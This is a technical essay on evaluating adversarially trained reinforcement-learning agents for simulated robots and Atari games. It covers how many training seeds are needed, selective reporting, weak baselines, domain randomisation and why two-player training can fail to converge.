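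*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents that navigate small grid worlds, also treats the choice of test maps as a separate source of uncertainty. More training seeds reduce the uncertainty about the method on the maps tested, but claims about other maps require testing on more maps. For simulated robots, a combination of mass and friction is the equivalent of a map. Fifty training runs tested at one mass would not show whether the gain holds at another.

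### Episode error and run error

The PPO agents that Virji and colleagues trained on Hopper show how misleading the number of test episodes can be. Over 100 episodes, the baseline scored 704.73 ± 260.15 and the RARL agent 1878.63 ± 969.02, where the ± figures are standard deviations between episodes. Dividing each by the square root of 100 gives standard errors of about 26 and 97. The standard error of the difference is then

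$$\sqrt{26^2 + 97^2} \approx 100.$$

The gap between the agents is 1,174 points, or nearly 12 standard errors, so luck in the test episodes can't explain it. But the calculation covers only these two trained agents, not what would happen if both were trained again. Virji and colleagues don't state which of their five runs produced the policies they tested.

For a claim about the method, the standard error of its average return has two parts:

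$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training runs, $m$ is the number of test episodes per agent, and the two σ's are the standard deviations between runs and between episodes. Extra episodes shrink only the second part. Suppose that the spread between runs is 1,000 points (an invented figure) and the spread between episodes is 969, as for the RARL agent:

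| Training runs | Test episodes per agent | Standard error of the method's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1,005 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 458 |
| 5 | 100 | 449 |
| 20 | 100 | 225 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes leaves the error almost unchanged, but dividing the original 100 episodes among five agents cuts it by more than half. If each method had only one run and the baseline's scores had the same spread, the 1,174-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 1,420.

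### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as though they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, averaged over the whole of training.

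The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much larger gap between the groups than others. Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose theirs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeated the demonstration with DDPG and then measured the error rate. They compared "Algo1" and "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, with five runs each, but both were the same DDPG code with the same settings. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, and a 95% interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. Both results would normally count as evidence that Algo1 was better.

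One study measured how often statistical tests find a false difference by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of the same DDPG variant. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of these draws. With five runs per group, Welch's test found one in slightly more than 5% of draws, and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, found one in about 10%. A false gain from five runs is therefore uncommon in any single comparison if the researchers use a proper test and don't choose which runs to include.

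Papers usually make more than one comparison, which raises the chance of a false gain. With five tasks and a 5% chance of a false gain on each, the chance of at least one is about 23% if the errors are independent. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this, for example by testing each of the five tasks at the 1% level. The correction matters more when a paper claims a gain on "at least one task" than when it finds gains on all five.

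### Calculating the number of runs

Too few runs can also hide a real gain. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gain of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of return between runs and Δ is the true gain in average return. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because both methods' averages are uncertain.

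If Δ equals σ, the formula gives 16 runs per method, and if Δ is half of σ, it gives 63. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives 16 seeds for a gain of 5 percentage points and about a hundred for a gain of 2. These figures imply a spread between runs of about 5 points.

The formula assumes independent runs, the same number of runs and the same spread for both methods, and returns that are roughly bell-shaped. If the spreads differ, $2\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. It also assumes that σ is known. With only a few runs, the test has to estimate σ from those same runs, which makes a gain harder to detect. The next table allows for this:

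| Runs per method | Smallest gain with 80% power | Example of a study with this many runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.1σ | Schott and colleagues |
| 5 | 2.0σ | Tessler and colleagues' search over settings |
| 10 | 1.3σ | Vinitsky and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.6σ | Pinto and colleagues |

σ depends on the algorithm and the task. Henderson and colleagues report standard errors over five runs on Hopper, and multiplying these by √5 gives σ, the standard deviation between runs. It is about 140 points for one PPO configuration and about 1,030 for a DDPG configuration. Detecting a gain of 300 points would therefore take about 4 runs per method with PPO and about 184 with DDPG. The formula underestimates the number needed when it is as small as 4, so 5 or 6 runs would be safer with PPO. Each σ is a rough estimate from only five runs. The true value could plausibly be 40% smaller or nearly three times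 as large, and the required number of runs is proportional to σ².

The number of runs matters for action-robust training, which uses DDPG. On HalfCheetah, Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with action noise to DDPG with weight noise. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size, and that ten runs would reduce this to 19% with a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which method is better. (A two-sided test would need 12 runs.) With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037. Five runs were therefore too few to reliably detect a gap of about 1,600 points between two methods that didn't involve an adversary.

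A pilot experiment can provide an estimate of σ, but a small pilot tends to underestimate it. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a five-run pilot underestimates σ by 40%, which leads to choosing 7 runs for a comparison that needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs in the comparison than the formula gives. The statistics guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about 10 pilot runs, which is more practical but leaves more uncertainty about σ.

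That guide also describes a paired comparison, in which both methods use the same seeds and the test is applied to the difference in returns for each seed. Pairing helps when a seed that is good for one method is also good for the other. Adversarial training and its baseline may start from the same weights, but the adversary soon changes the data that the agent sees, so this benefit could disappear. If the paired returns are uncorrelated, a paired comparison needs as many runs as an unpaired one.

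The number of runs needed also depends on the measure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, a three-seed pilot could only have supported a gap of about 20 percentage points in success. When the measure was whether each run learned the task at all, detecting a 10-point difference took 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference took 369. The claim that an adversary mainly prevents bad runs is also about the share of runs that fail, so testing it needs a large sample.

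In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, 3 seeds left the order of the methods unclear for most of training. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval shrank by more than half from two seeds to three, and by nearly half from three to five. Beyond five, extra seeds helped less on most tasks. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones, so a narrow interval from three runs is not a good reason to stop. *CRAX* uses ten seeds, which leaves some intervals at around 30%.

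Large samples of training runs are practical on the standard robot tasks. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task on simulated robots in 2017. By comparison, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

### Intervals and the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to imitate published studies. The published median scores were often far from the medians that many runs would give, and at least two algorithms may have been ranked in the wrong order. Getting a reliable median took 50 to 100 runs.

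*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends reporting an interval instead of a single number. Its version of the bootstrap randomly redraws the runs within each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. This worked well with ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. It worked partly because it pooled 26 games. Adversarial training papers often use four or five robot tasks, so they benefit much less from pooling. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap on a single task with fewer than 20 runs.

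Agarwal and colleagues advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant", while Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test. A 95% interval for the difference between two methods suits both approaches, because it shows whether zero is plausible and how large the gain might be. The two methods' separate intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so checking for overlap is not a substitute.

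To summarise scores, Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary average, and needs fewer runs than the median. But for a robustness claim it can discard the very runs that matter. Suppose that eight baseline runs on one task score

500, 700, 3,000, 3,000, 3,100, 3,100, 3,200 and 3,200,

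and that an adversary raises the two bad runs to 2,800 without changing the others. The ordinary average rises from 2,475 to 3,025, while the interquartile mean stays at 3,050.

A plot of every run avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. The 2017 RARL paper's plots of returns sorted from worst to best contain much the same information, and are more useful than a single average for judging whether an adversary prevents failures.

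### Choosing which run to report

When researchers train many agents but report only the best, they can create an apparent gain. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of 5 runs scores on average 1.2 standard deviations above the method's mean, and the best of 20 scores 1.9 above it. A team that compares its best adversarial agent with an average baseline will usually find a gain even if adversarial training has no effect. Henderson and colleagues criticise the selection of the top few runs for the same reason. Reporting the best agent from each method is fair only if both methods had the same number of runs.

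Choosing the best point within a run has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tested one of their ATLA agents on Hopper at several points in training. Under one attack, its return was 3,181 after 80% of training and 2,244 at the end, so picking the earlier checkpoint would have raised the result by about 40%. On Atari, the paper on a newer algorithm reported its maximum score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm the same way, it far exceeded the newer one's published score. Selecting a checkpoint is legitimate if the researchers choose it on validation episodes and then test it on new ones.

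The median run is a better guide to what a user should expect, but it can hide failures. With 21 agents, ten could collapse under attack without changing the median. The worst run would show such a collapse, which matters to someone who can train only once. However, the worst of 20 runs will usually score lower than the worst of 5 from the same method, so comparing worst runs also requires the same number of runs for each method. The lower quartile is often a reasonable compromise because it reflects the bad runs without depending on a single one.

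For ATLA, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and task, and reported and released the one with median robustness. The ± figures in their tables come from 50 episodes of that agent, so they reflect variation between episodes and don't show how much the 21 agents differed.

Zhang and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of how they ranked the agents. In the paper's appendix, they describe ranking them by their lowest return under four attacks, then training learned attackers against the median agent only. In their notes on the released code, they describe ranking them by the strongest of six attacks. The appendix is more detailed. It is also more plausible, because the learned attack involved training 100 to 200 adversaries per agent, and using it to rank all 21 agents would have taken 2,100 to 4,200 adversaries for every method on every task.

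If the appendix is right, the reported agent may not be the median under the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, the PPO agent with a memory but no defence scored 2,899 under the strongest of the four ranking attacks and −886 under the learned attack. Ranking attacks that are so much weaker may not order such agents correctly by robustness. This doesn't obviously favour ATLA, since every method went through the same procedure, but it does mean that the reported agent is the median under the ranking attacks, not necessarily in the final figures. The notes advise anyone comparing a new method with ATLA to train at least ten agents and report the median one.

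The 2020 plots by Zhang and colleagues, which cover at least 15 agents per method, contain better evidence about the spread. Under the strongest attack, SA-PPO, their defended version of PPO, generally had the higher median and the higher quartiles, so its advantage isn't the product of one lucky run. The plots also let a reader check whether the single agents in the paper's main table are typical. (The caption gives at least 15 agents per box in one sentence and 30 in another, so a second team should check the number before calculating anything from it.)

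### Three seeds in a path-finding study

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained a policy to guide four agents to their goals on an 8×8 grid while an attacker falsified their observations. Under the most damaging of the 21 attack settings tested, 2.5% of agents reached their goals with ordinary PPO and 59.2% with adversarial training. Ahmed then fine-tuned the adversarially trained policy with an added term that encourages it to keep the same action when noise changes its observations. Ahmed ran this last stage with three seeds, which gave 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, an average of 77.5%.

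Three seeds are probably enough to show the improvement over ordinary PPO, even though PPO was run only once. If PPO varied as much between runs as the fine-tuned policies did, the 75-point gap would be more than ten times its standard error.

The improvement from 59.2% to 77.5% is much less certain. The 59.2% also comes from a single run of adversarial training. Ahmed argues that the improvement is robust to the choice of seed because all three fine-tuned policies beat the adversarially trained one. But if the two methods were equally good and all four runs independent, the adversarially trained policy would come last one time in four by chance. A t-test that assumes the same spread for both methods gives p = 0.12, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −12 to 48 percentage points.

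Even these calculations are generous, because the three runs weren't independent. All three started from the same adversarially trained policy, which Ahmed describes as the strongest available, so their spread reflects only the last 50,000 steps of training. Repeating the whole procedure could produce a wider spread, and starting from a weaker policy could lower the average.

The test is also noisy. Each attack setting had 30 episodes with four agents, so 72.5% means 87 of 120 agents reached their goals. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. Agents that block each other tend to fail together, which could raise the standard error to nearly 8 points. Ahmed used the same maps for every policy, which removes some of this noise from the comparison, but much of the difference between 72.5% and 84.2% could still come from having so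 few episodes.

Ahmed also reports a gain of 2.4 points in average success over the 21 attack settings, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9 that he calculated by resampling the settings. The interval indicates whether the gain depends on a few settings, but not whether it would recur after retraining.

A stronger test would be to train policies from scratch with both methods, using at least three new seeds for each. With three seeds each, the probability that every fine-tuned policy would beat every adversarially trained one by chance is 1 in 20, instead of 1 in 4.

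## How much of the gain depends on the baseline?

A gain is the difference between two returns, so it can be large because the new method did well or because the baseline did badly. The comparison can be unfair in three main ways. Researchers may not train the baseline well enough for it to learn the task properly. They may train it competently but try many more settings for their own method. Or they may leave out a simpler technique, such as training on randomly varied physics, that would have made the agent just as robust without an adversary.

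### A baseline that barely learned

In the reimplementation by Virji and colleagues, the ordinary PPO agent scored 668 on HalfCheetah. No published PPO score is a fair comparison, because it would need to be for the same version of the task and the same number of training steps, and Virji and colleagues don't say how many steps they trained for.

The nearest comparisons include their own TD3 baseline, which scored 4,564 on the same task, and the best TRPO policy in the 2017 RARL paper, which scored 5,093. Vinitsky and colleagues got an average of 5,659 from ordinary PPO, even though they tested it at masses and frictions it hadn't trained on. But they trained it for 70 million steps, probably far more than a small reimplementation could run, so PPO needn't have matched that score here.

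The score also indicates how fast the agent moves. HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, which is at most 0.6 if the motor commands stay within range. The PPO agent's return of 668 over 1,000 steps therefore means it had learned to move forward at an average of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 metres per second, which is too slow to count as running. The TD3 baseline ran at about 5 metres per second.

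The Hopper results show how a weak baseline can produce a gain. Adding the adversary gained 1,174 points with PPO but only 174 with TD3. The ordinary TD3 agent beat the adversarially trained PPO agent by almost 1,400 points, so switching from PPO to TD3 helped more than adding an adversary to PPO. A poorly trained Hopper agent has a lot of room to improve, and either an adversary or a better learning rate might help by stopping it from settling into a poor behavior such as standing still.

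A weak baseline doesn't guarantee a gain, though. On HalfCheetah, the PPO agents differed by only 18 points, while adversarial training improved on the much stronger TD3 baseline by 558. If an agent can't run yet, practice at running under attack may not teach it much. So the PPO results are weak evidence for or against adversarial training, and the 167% gain on Hopper deserves less weight than the 12% gain for TD3 on HalfCheetah.

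### Settings tried for each method

The action-robust study by Tessler and colleagues had a competent baseline, but the search for settings favoured the new methods. If they tried every combination of their five values of α, four update ratios and three noise schemes, they tested 60 settings for PR-MDP and another 60 for NR-MDP.

The appendix suggests a smaller search. For each method, one set of plots varies α and the noise scheme (15 combinations), and another varies α and the update ratio (20 combinations). The two sets probably share five combinations, which leaves 30 distinct ones. The search for NR-MDP may have included a few more, because its 1:1 update ratio isn't among the four listed.

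For DDPG, they state only that parameter-space noise performed best. This suggests that they tried only the same three noise schemes for DDPG, although they may have tried other settings without mentioning them. If so, the search for each new method was 10 to 20 times larger than the search for the DDPG baseline. With five training runs per setting, that is 150 to 300 runs for each new method, compared with 15 for DDPG.

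Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because DDPG has no adversary and therefore no α to tune. But DDPG has many other settings, including its learning rates, the amount of noise and the number of updates per time step. A fair search would make a similar number of attempts to tune those.

### The best of many noisy scores

A larger search helps because it can find better settings and because it creates more chances for a setting to score well by luck. The effect of luck exists even if every setting is equally good.

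Suppose that returns vary between training runs with standard deviation σ, and that a team averages $n$ runs for each of $k$ settings. If the settings don't differ in quality, the best average will still exceed the true one by about

$$c_k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.85 for 3 draws, 2.04 for 30 and 2.32 for 60. The last column of the table uses a σ of 1,030 points, the rough figure for one DDPG configuration on Hopper in the results of Henderson and colleagues.

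| Settings tried, five runs each | Expected excess of the best average | In points on Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.38σ | 390 |
| 15 | 0.78σ | 800 |
| 30 | 0.91σ | 940 |
| 60 | 1.04σ | 1,070 |

A method tried with 30 settings would therefore appear to beat an identical baseline tried with 3 by about 550 points. With 60 settings, the false gain would be about 680 points.

This is close to a worst case. If one setting is far better than the rest, luck has less effect on which one is chosen, and the excess shrinks. Luck is a bigger concern for NR-MDP than for PR-MDP, because only PR-MDP's results showed a clear trend with α.

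Retraining both chosen agents with fresh seeds removes the luck and takes only five or ten runs each. Testing on other tasks, as Tessler and colleagues did, also removes it. Neither step corrects for a poorly tuned baseline. If DDPG needed a different learning rate, its published scores will be too low on every task and with every seed.

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, Vinitsky and colleagues tried the same six hyperparameter settings for every method, combining two learning rates with three values of λ, which controls how PPO estimates whether an action turned out well. They ran each setting once, with seed 0, then trained each method's best setting with seeds 0 to 9. Because seed 0 was also used to choose the setting, luck may have slightly inflated its result, but this affects only one of the ten runs.

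An equal search can still favor one method, because its six settings might include a good one for that method and none for another. Vinitsky and colleagues also fixed the adversary's limit at 0.25 without searching over it, and a single adversary could be more sensitive to that limit than a group. The single adversary is a baseline in their paper, and a team proposing a successor to RARL has the same incentive to neglect RARL as earlier teams had to neglect ordinary training.

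### Populations of adversaries and randomised physics

The gain from training with a single adversary instead of ordinary training could look much less impressive when compared with two alternatives. The simpler one, domain randomisation, has no adversary. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new mass and friction from a fixed range, and the agent learns to do well on average over that range. Vinitsky and colleagues compared it with their own method, RAP, which draws one of several adversaries at random for each episode.

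The motivating example for RAP is a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. A single adversary with a fixed policy always blows the same way in a given situation, so the robot can lean against the wind. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall over. With several adversaries, if the robot leans into a north wind, another adversary can profit by blowing from the south. The robot can't tell which adversary it faces, so it has to walk carefully.

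Each adversary learns only from the episodes it plays. The adversaries differ because they start from different random weights, not because the training objective makes them differ.

The comparison covered PPO alone, domain randomisation, and one, three or five adversaries, with ten training runs each. The validation physics used to choose the settings varied overall mass and friction. The eight test cases combined high friction on some parts of the simulation with low friction on the others.

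| Training | Hopper, validation | Hopper, test | HalfCheetah, validation | HalfCheetah, test | Ant, validation | Ant, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO alone | 1,182 | 472 | 5,659 | 5,592 | 6,336 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 | 5,593 | 5,664 | 6,349 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 | 5,912 | 6,046 | 6,432 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 | 6,323 | 6,406 | 6,438 | 3,203 |
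| Domain randomisation | 2,662 | 1,636 | 3,864 | 3,656 | 6,743 | 3,613 |

On the Hopper tests, a paper with only the first two rows could report that training against an adversary nearly doubles the return. The last row shows that domain randomisation, which varies mass and friction, more than triples it. Domain randomisation also came first on Ant, but on HalfCheetah it came last by a wide margin, and training against five adversaries came first.

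Domain randomisation had an advantage here because Vinitsky and colleagues trained it on exactly the range of physics used for validation, which is why they call it an oracle. That approach works when someone knows the range in advance, for example that a robot's mass is uncertain by 30%. The Hopper result does mean that beating plain PPO is weak evidence that the adversary was necessary, though adversaries may still be useful when no one knows what will change.

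The Hopper averages also combine very different results across tests. Training with three adversaries gave returns of about 2,080 to 2,240 on five of the eight tests, but only about 600 on the other three. Domain randomisation stayed between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, so its worst result was much better even though it lost on five tests. Training with a single adversary produced the same split with lower returns. It did slightly worse than plain PPO on three tests, so its apparent doubling of PPO's average return comes entirely from the other five.

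Plain PPO may be a weak baseline on Hopper. Its validation average was only 1,182, even though mass and friction stayed within 30% of normal. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent scored 3,168 at standard physics. Either PPO is very sensitive to these changes in physics or these agents never learned to hop well. Distinguishing the two would require the agents' return at exactly standard physics, not just the average.

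Domain randomisation seems to have failed on HalfCheetah because of the chosen range. Vinitsky and colleagues multiplied friction by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9, so the floor was always more slippery than normal. The agent learned to do well at the lowest frictions at the expense of the rest. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. A team could make this baseline look strong or weak by its choice of range, so a paper that includes it should justify the range or try several.

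RAP's advantage over a single adversary is large on Hopper, moderate on HalfCheetah and absent on the Ant tests, where five adversaries scored 3,203 and one scored 3,206. Test return on Hopper rose as the number of adversaries increased to three and then roughly declined, perhaps because the total number of training steps stayed fixed and each adversary got a smaller share.

The most direct evidence for RAP comes from swapping adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but badly against those from other runs, although every adversary had the same limit. Agents trained against three adversaries also coped with those from other runs. The three might have been weaker attackers, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge, but the results under changed physics make that less likely.

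They also suggest, but didn't test, a simpler alternative to RAP, a single adversary with a random number among its inputs. It could make the wind blow from the north in some episodes and from the south in others. If this worked as well as RAP, the benefit would come from unpredictability and the population of adversaries would be unnecessary.

### Rankings in the RRLS benchmark

Zouitine and colleagues made a broader comparison for RRLS, training plain TD3, domain randomisation, RARL, NR-MDP and M2TD3 for five million steps, with ten runs per method on each of five tasks. In M2TD3, the adversary chooses the physics directly and the critic receives the adversary's choice as an input. They then tested each agent on a grid that varied three properties at once, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass.

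As before, plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. (HumanoidStandup is a human-shaped robot that has to get up from the floor.)

| Task | RARL, worst case | NR-MDP, worst case | Domain randomisation, worst case | RARL, average | NR-MDP, average | Domain randomisation, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.44 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.13 | −0.10 | 1.07 | −1.30 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
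| Hopper | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.86 | −0.99 | −0.85 | 2.08 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.44 | −2.22 | 0.04 | 0.47 | −0.83 | 1.15 |
| Walker | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.57 | −0.35 | −1.08 | 1.22 |
| Mean | 0.33 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.30 | −0.58 | 1.68 |

Domain randomisation had the best average return on every task. In the worst case, M2TD3 usually did best, and domain randomisation beat RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. One sentence in the paper states that comparison backwards, but the raw returns agree with the table. RARL beat domain randomisation on Ant and HumanoidStandup. NR-MDP did worse than plain TD3 in the worst case on all five tasks.

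Normalised scores can make small differences look important. RARL's worst-case score of 0.50 on Hopper corresponds to a return of 170, compared with 69 for TD3 and 274 for M2TD3. A good Hopper agent scores above 3,000, so all three agents soon fall over in the worst-case physics. The gap between TD3 and M2TD3 sets the scale, and on HumanoidStandup that gap is smaller than the spread between runs. HumanoidStandup also accounts for most of NR-MDP's poor worst-case mean, which would be about −0.18 without it.

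The choice of test physics also favours domain randomisation here, because it trained on the same range that was tested. On Hopper, the standard torso mass is 3.53, but the test grid runs only from 0.1 to 3.0, so an agent trained at standard physics was never tested with the torso mass it trained on. On HalfCheetah, the standard friction is 0.4 and the grid runs from 0.1 to 4.0, so most of the grid was less slippery than normal. This may be why domain randomisation did so well on HalfCheetah in this study and so badly in the one by Vinitsky and colleagues, although the learning algorithm differed too.

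These may not be fair tests of RARL and NR-MDP. RARL's average return on HalfCheetah was 207, which means the cheetah barely ran, while Virji and colleagues' TD3 version scored 5,122 at standard physics. Changed physics probably explains part of that gap. But the RARL agents also scored about −74 against their own adversaries, so the adversary may have been too strong for them to learn the task. In that case, the benchmark repeats the first mistake described in this section, to RARL's disadvantage. Zouitine and colleagues list settings for TD3 and M2TD3 but describe no search over the adversary's strength.

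NR-MDP's HalfCheetah agents, by contrast, scored 10,990 against their own adversaries but averaged only 1,389 over the grid, so they had learned to do the task well under the disturbance they trained for but failed under others.

Anyone reusing the benchmark's code should check its formula for the blended action. The benchmark gives it as $\alpha a + (1-\alpha)\bar{a}$, while Tessler and colleagues use $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$, so copying α = 0.1 from the 2019 paper would give the adversary 90% of the control. The score of 10,990 suggests that Zouitine and colleagues didn't make this mistake, since an agent with a tenth of the control could hardly run that fast against an adversary.

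The 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues averages the results of adversarial methods together with those of other methods, so it doesn't show whether training against an adversary works better than randomising the physics when both get the same tuning.

### Entropy as a simpler route

SAC also rewards varied actions, which is called entropy regularisation and offers another route to robustness without an adversary. Zouitine and colleagues say in their review of earlier work that this makes SAC robust, but neither they nor Vinitsky and colleagues included SAC in their comparisons.

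A one-step problem shows why varied actions can amount to protection against an adversary. The policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and receives reward $r(a)$. SAC maximises the average reward plus τ times the entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, where τ sets how much variety is worth. For any other set of probabilities $q$, the sum $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log q(a)$ is at least as large as $H(\pi)$, and the two are equal when $q = \pi$. Therefore

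$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \tau H(\pi) \;=\; \min_q \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \tau\log q(a)\big].$$

Maximising the right-hand side over policies gives a max-min problem. An imaginary adversary chooses $q$, which changes the reward of each action. It gives the smallest bonus to the actions the policy takes most often, which penalises the policy for relying on one action.

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the entropy weight τ is 0.1. Without entropy, the best policy always takes the first action. With entropy, it takes that action about 73% of the time, and its average reward falls slightly, to 0.97. If the first action's reward then drops to 0.5, the policy without entropy gets 0.5 and the policy with entropy gets about 0.61. Here, entropy slightly lowers clean return but improves the result when conditions change, as one would expect adversarial training to do.

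This equation covers changes to the reward. Changing masses or disturbing motors alters what happens after an action, so the argument doesn't necessarily apply to those cases. The benefit in the example also depends on sampling actions at test time. Researchers often test SAC with its average action instead, which removes the random variation in its actions. The policy may still have learned to avoid situations where small errors have serious consequences.

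SAC existed by 2018, so Tessler and colleagues could have used it as a baseline. A good test now would be to train four versions of the same agent, with and without the entropy term and with and without the adversary. τ would need as thorough a search as α. If the adversary helps only when the entropy term is absent, the two have much the same effect. Casper and colleagues' results fit that pattern, since ordinary RARL helped their PPO agents on HalfCheetah but barely changed their SAC agents. But their two experiments differed in other ways, and PPO can also include an entropy term.

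### Ordinary agents under natural image changes

The baseline problem takes a different form for attacks on observations. As expected, the ordinary agent does badly under the attack used to train the defended agent. This result doesn't show how the two agents compare under changes that neither trained for.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, studied this on Atari games, where the agent's input is the screen image. The paper uses simple changes to the image that require no knowledge of the agent's network: adjusted brightness and contrast, blurring, a small rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts.

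These changes can do as much damage as an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's choice. In BankHeist, the attack reduced the agent's score to 15, while rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees reduced it to 2. In Pong, shifting the image by two pixels along one axis and one along the other gave −21, the lowest possible score. But the attack sometimes did more damage. In Riverraid, it reduced the score to 1,168, while compression artefacts reduced it to 2,589.

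Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by the Atari version of Zhang and colleagues' defence. The defended agents were more vulnerable to several of the natural changes. In the abstract, Korkmaz concludes more broadly that ordinary training produces more robust policies. Korkmaz (2024), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, also argues that defended agents generalise less well. The finding about several kinds of image change is narrower than either conclusion, but it is enough to refute the idea that a defended agent is more robust in general.

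In defence of these methods, their robustness claims cover only changes within a stated budget ε, here the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Korkmaz's brightness setting for BankHeist multiplies each pixel by 1.2 and adds 40, so a grey pixel of 100 becomes 160 on a scale of 0 to 255. Shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. Both changes are far outside a budget of a few brightness levels, so an agent's failure under them doesn't contradict a claim about worst-case return within ε.

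The reply is weaker if the budget is meant to represent changes too small for a person to care about. Korkmaz measured how different the images look, using a neural network whose ratings resemble people's. By that measure, the rotated BankHeist screen was closer to the original (0.052) than the attacked one was (0.066). Blurring made a larger difference than either (0.167). A limit on each pixel can therefore allow some changes that look larger than others it forbids.

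The reply also doesn't address whether the defence makes the agent worse in other ways. If an ordinary agent copes better with a tilted or brighter screen, a test within ε can't detect that. A third agent, trained on randomly shifted, rotated and brightened screens (the equivalent of domain randomisation for images), would be a useful baseline. It might do best under natural changes and still fail under the calculated attack. The choice between the agents would then depend on which disturbance the user expects.

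## When has training against an adversary converged?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a return that has stopped rising usually means that the agent has stopped improving. With two learners, the protagonist's return also depends on the adversary, so a flat curve means only that neither is gaining on the other. They may have solved the max-min problem, or they may be going in circles, with each new protagonist beating the latest adversary but losing to an older one. The adversary may also have stopped learning, so that the protagonist has settled against a weak or predictable opponent.

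### A game that never settles

A game with two numbers shows how this happens. The protagonist chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$, and the adversary chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, because when one player chooses 0, the other cannot change the product.

Suppose that both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y - \eta x$$

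Squaring and adding gives the squared distance from the solution:

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the solution, however small η is. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 1), the first step leads to (1.1, 0.9). The players circle the solution about once every 63 steps, and each loop is 37% wider than the last. The return swings between positive and negative values that nearly cancel over the first loop, so a smoothed learning curve would stay near 0, the return at the solution.

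RARL's players take turns instead. If the adversary responds to the protagonist's new $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ stays constant, so the players follow the same closed loop forever rather than spiralling outwards. A turn of N steps has the same effect here as one step of size Nη, so the players move outwards again once Nη exceeds 2. At η = 0.1, this happens with more than 20 steps per turn.

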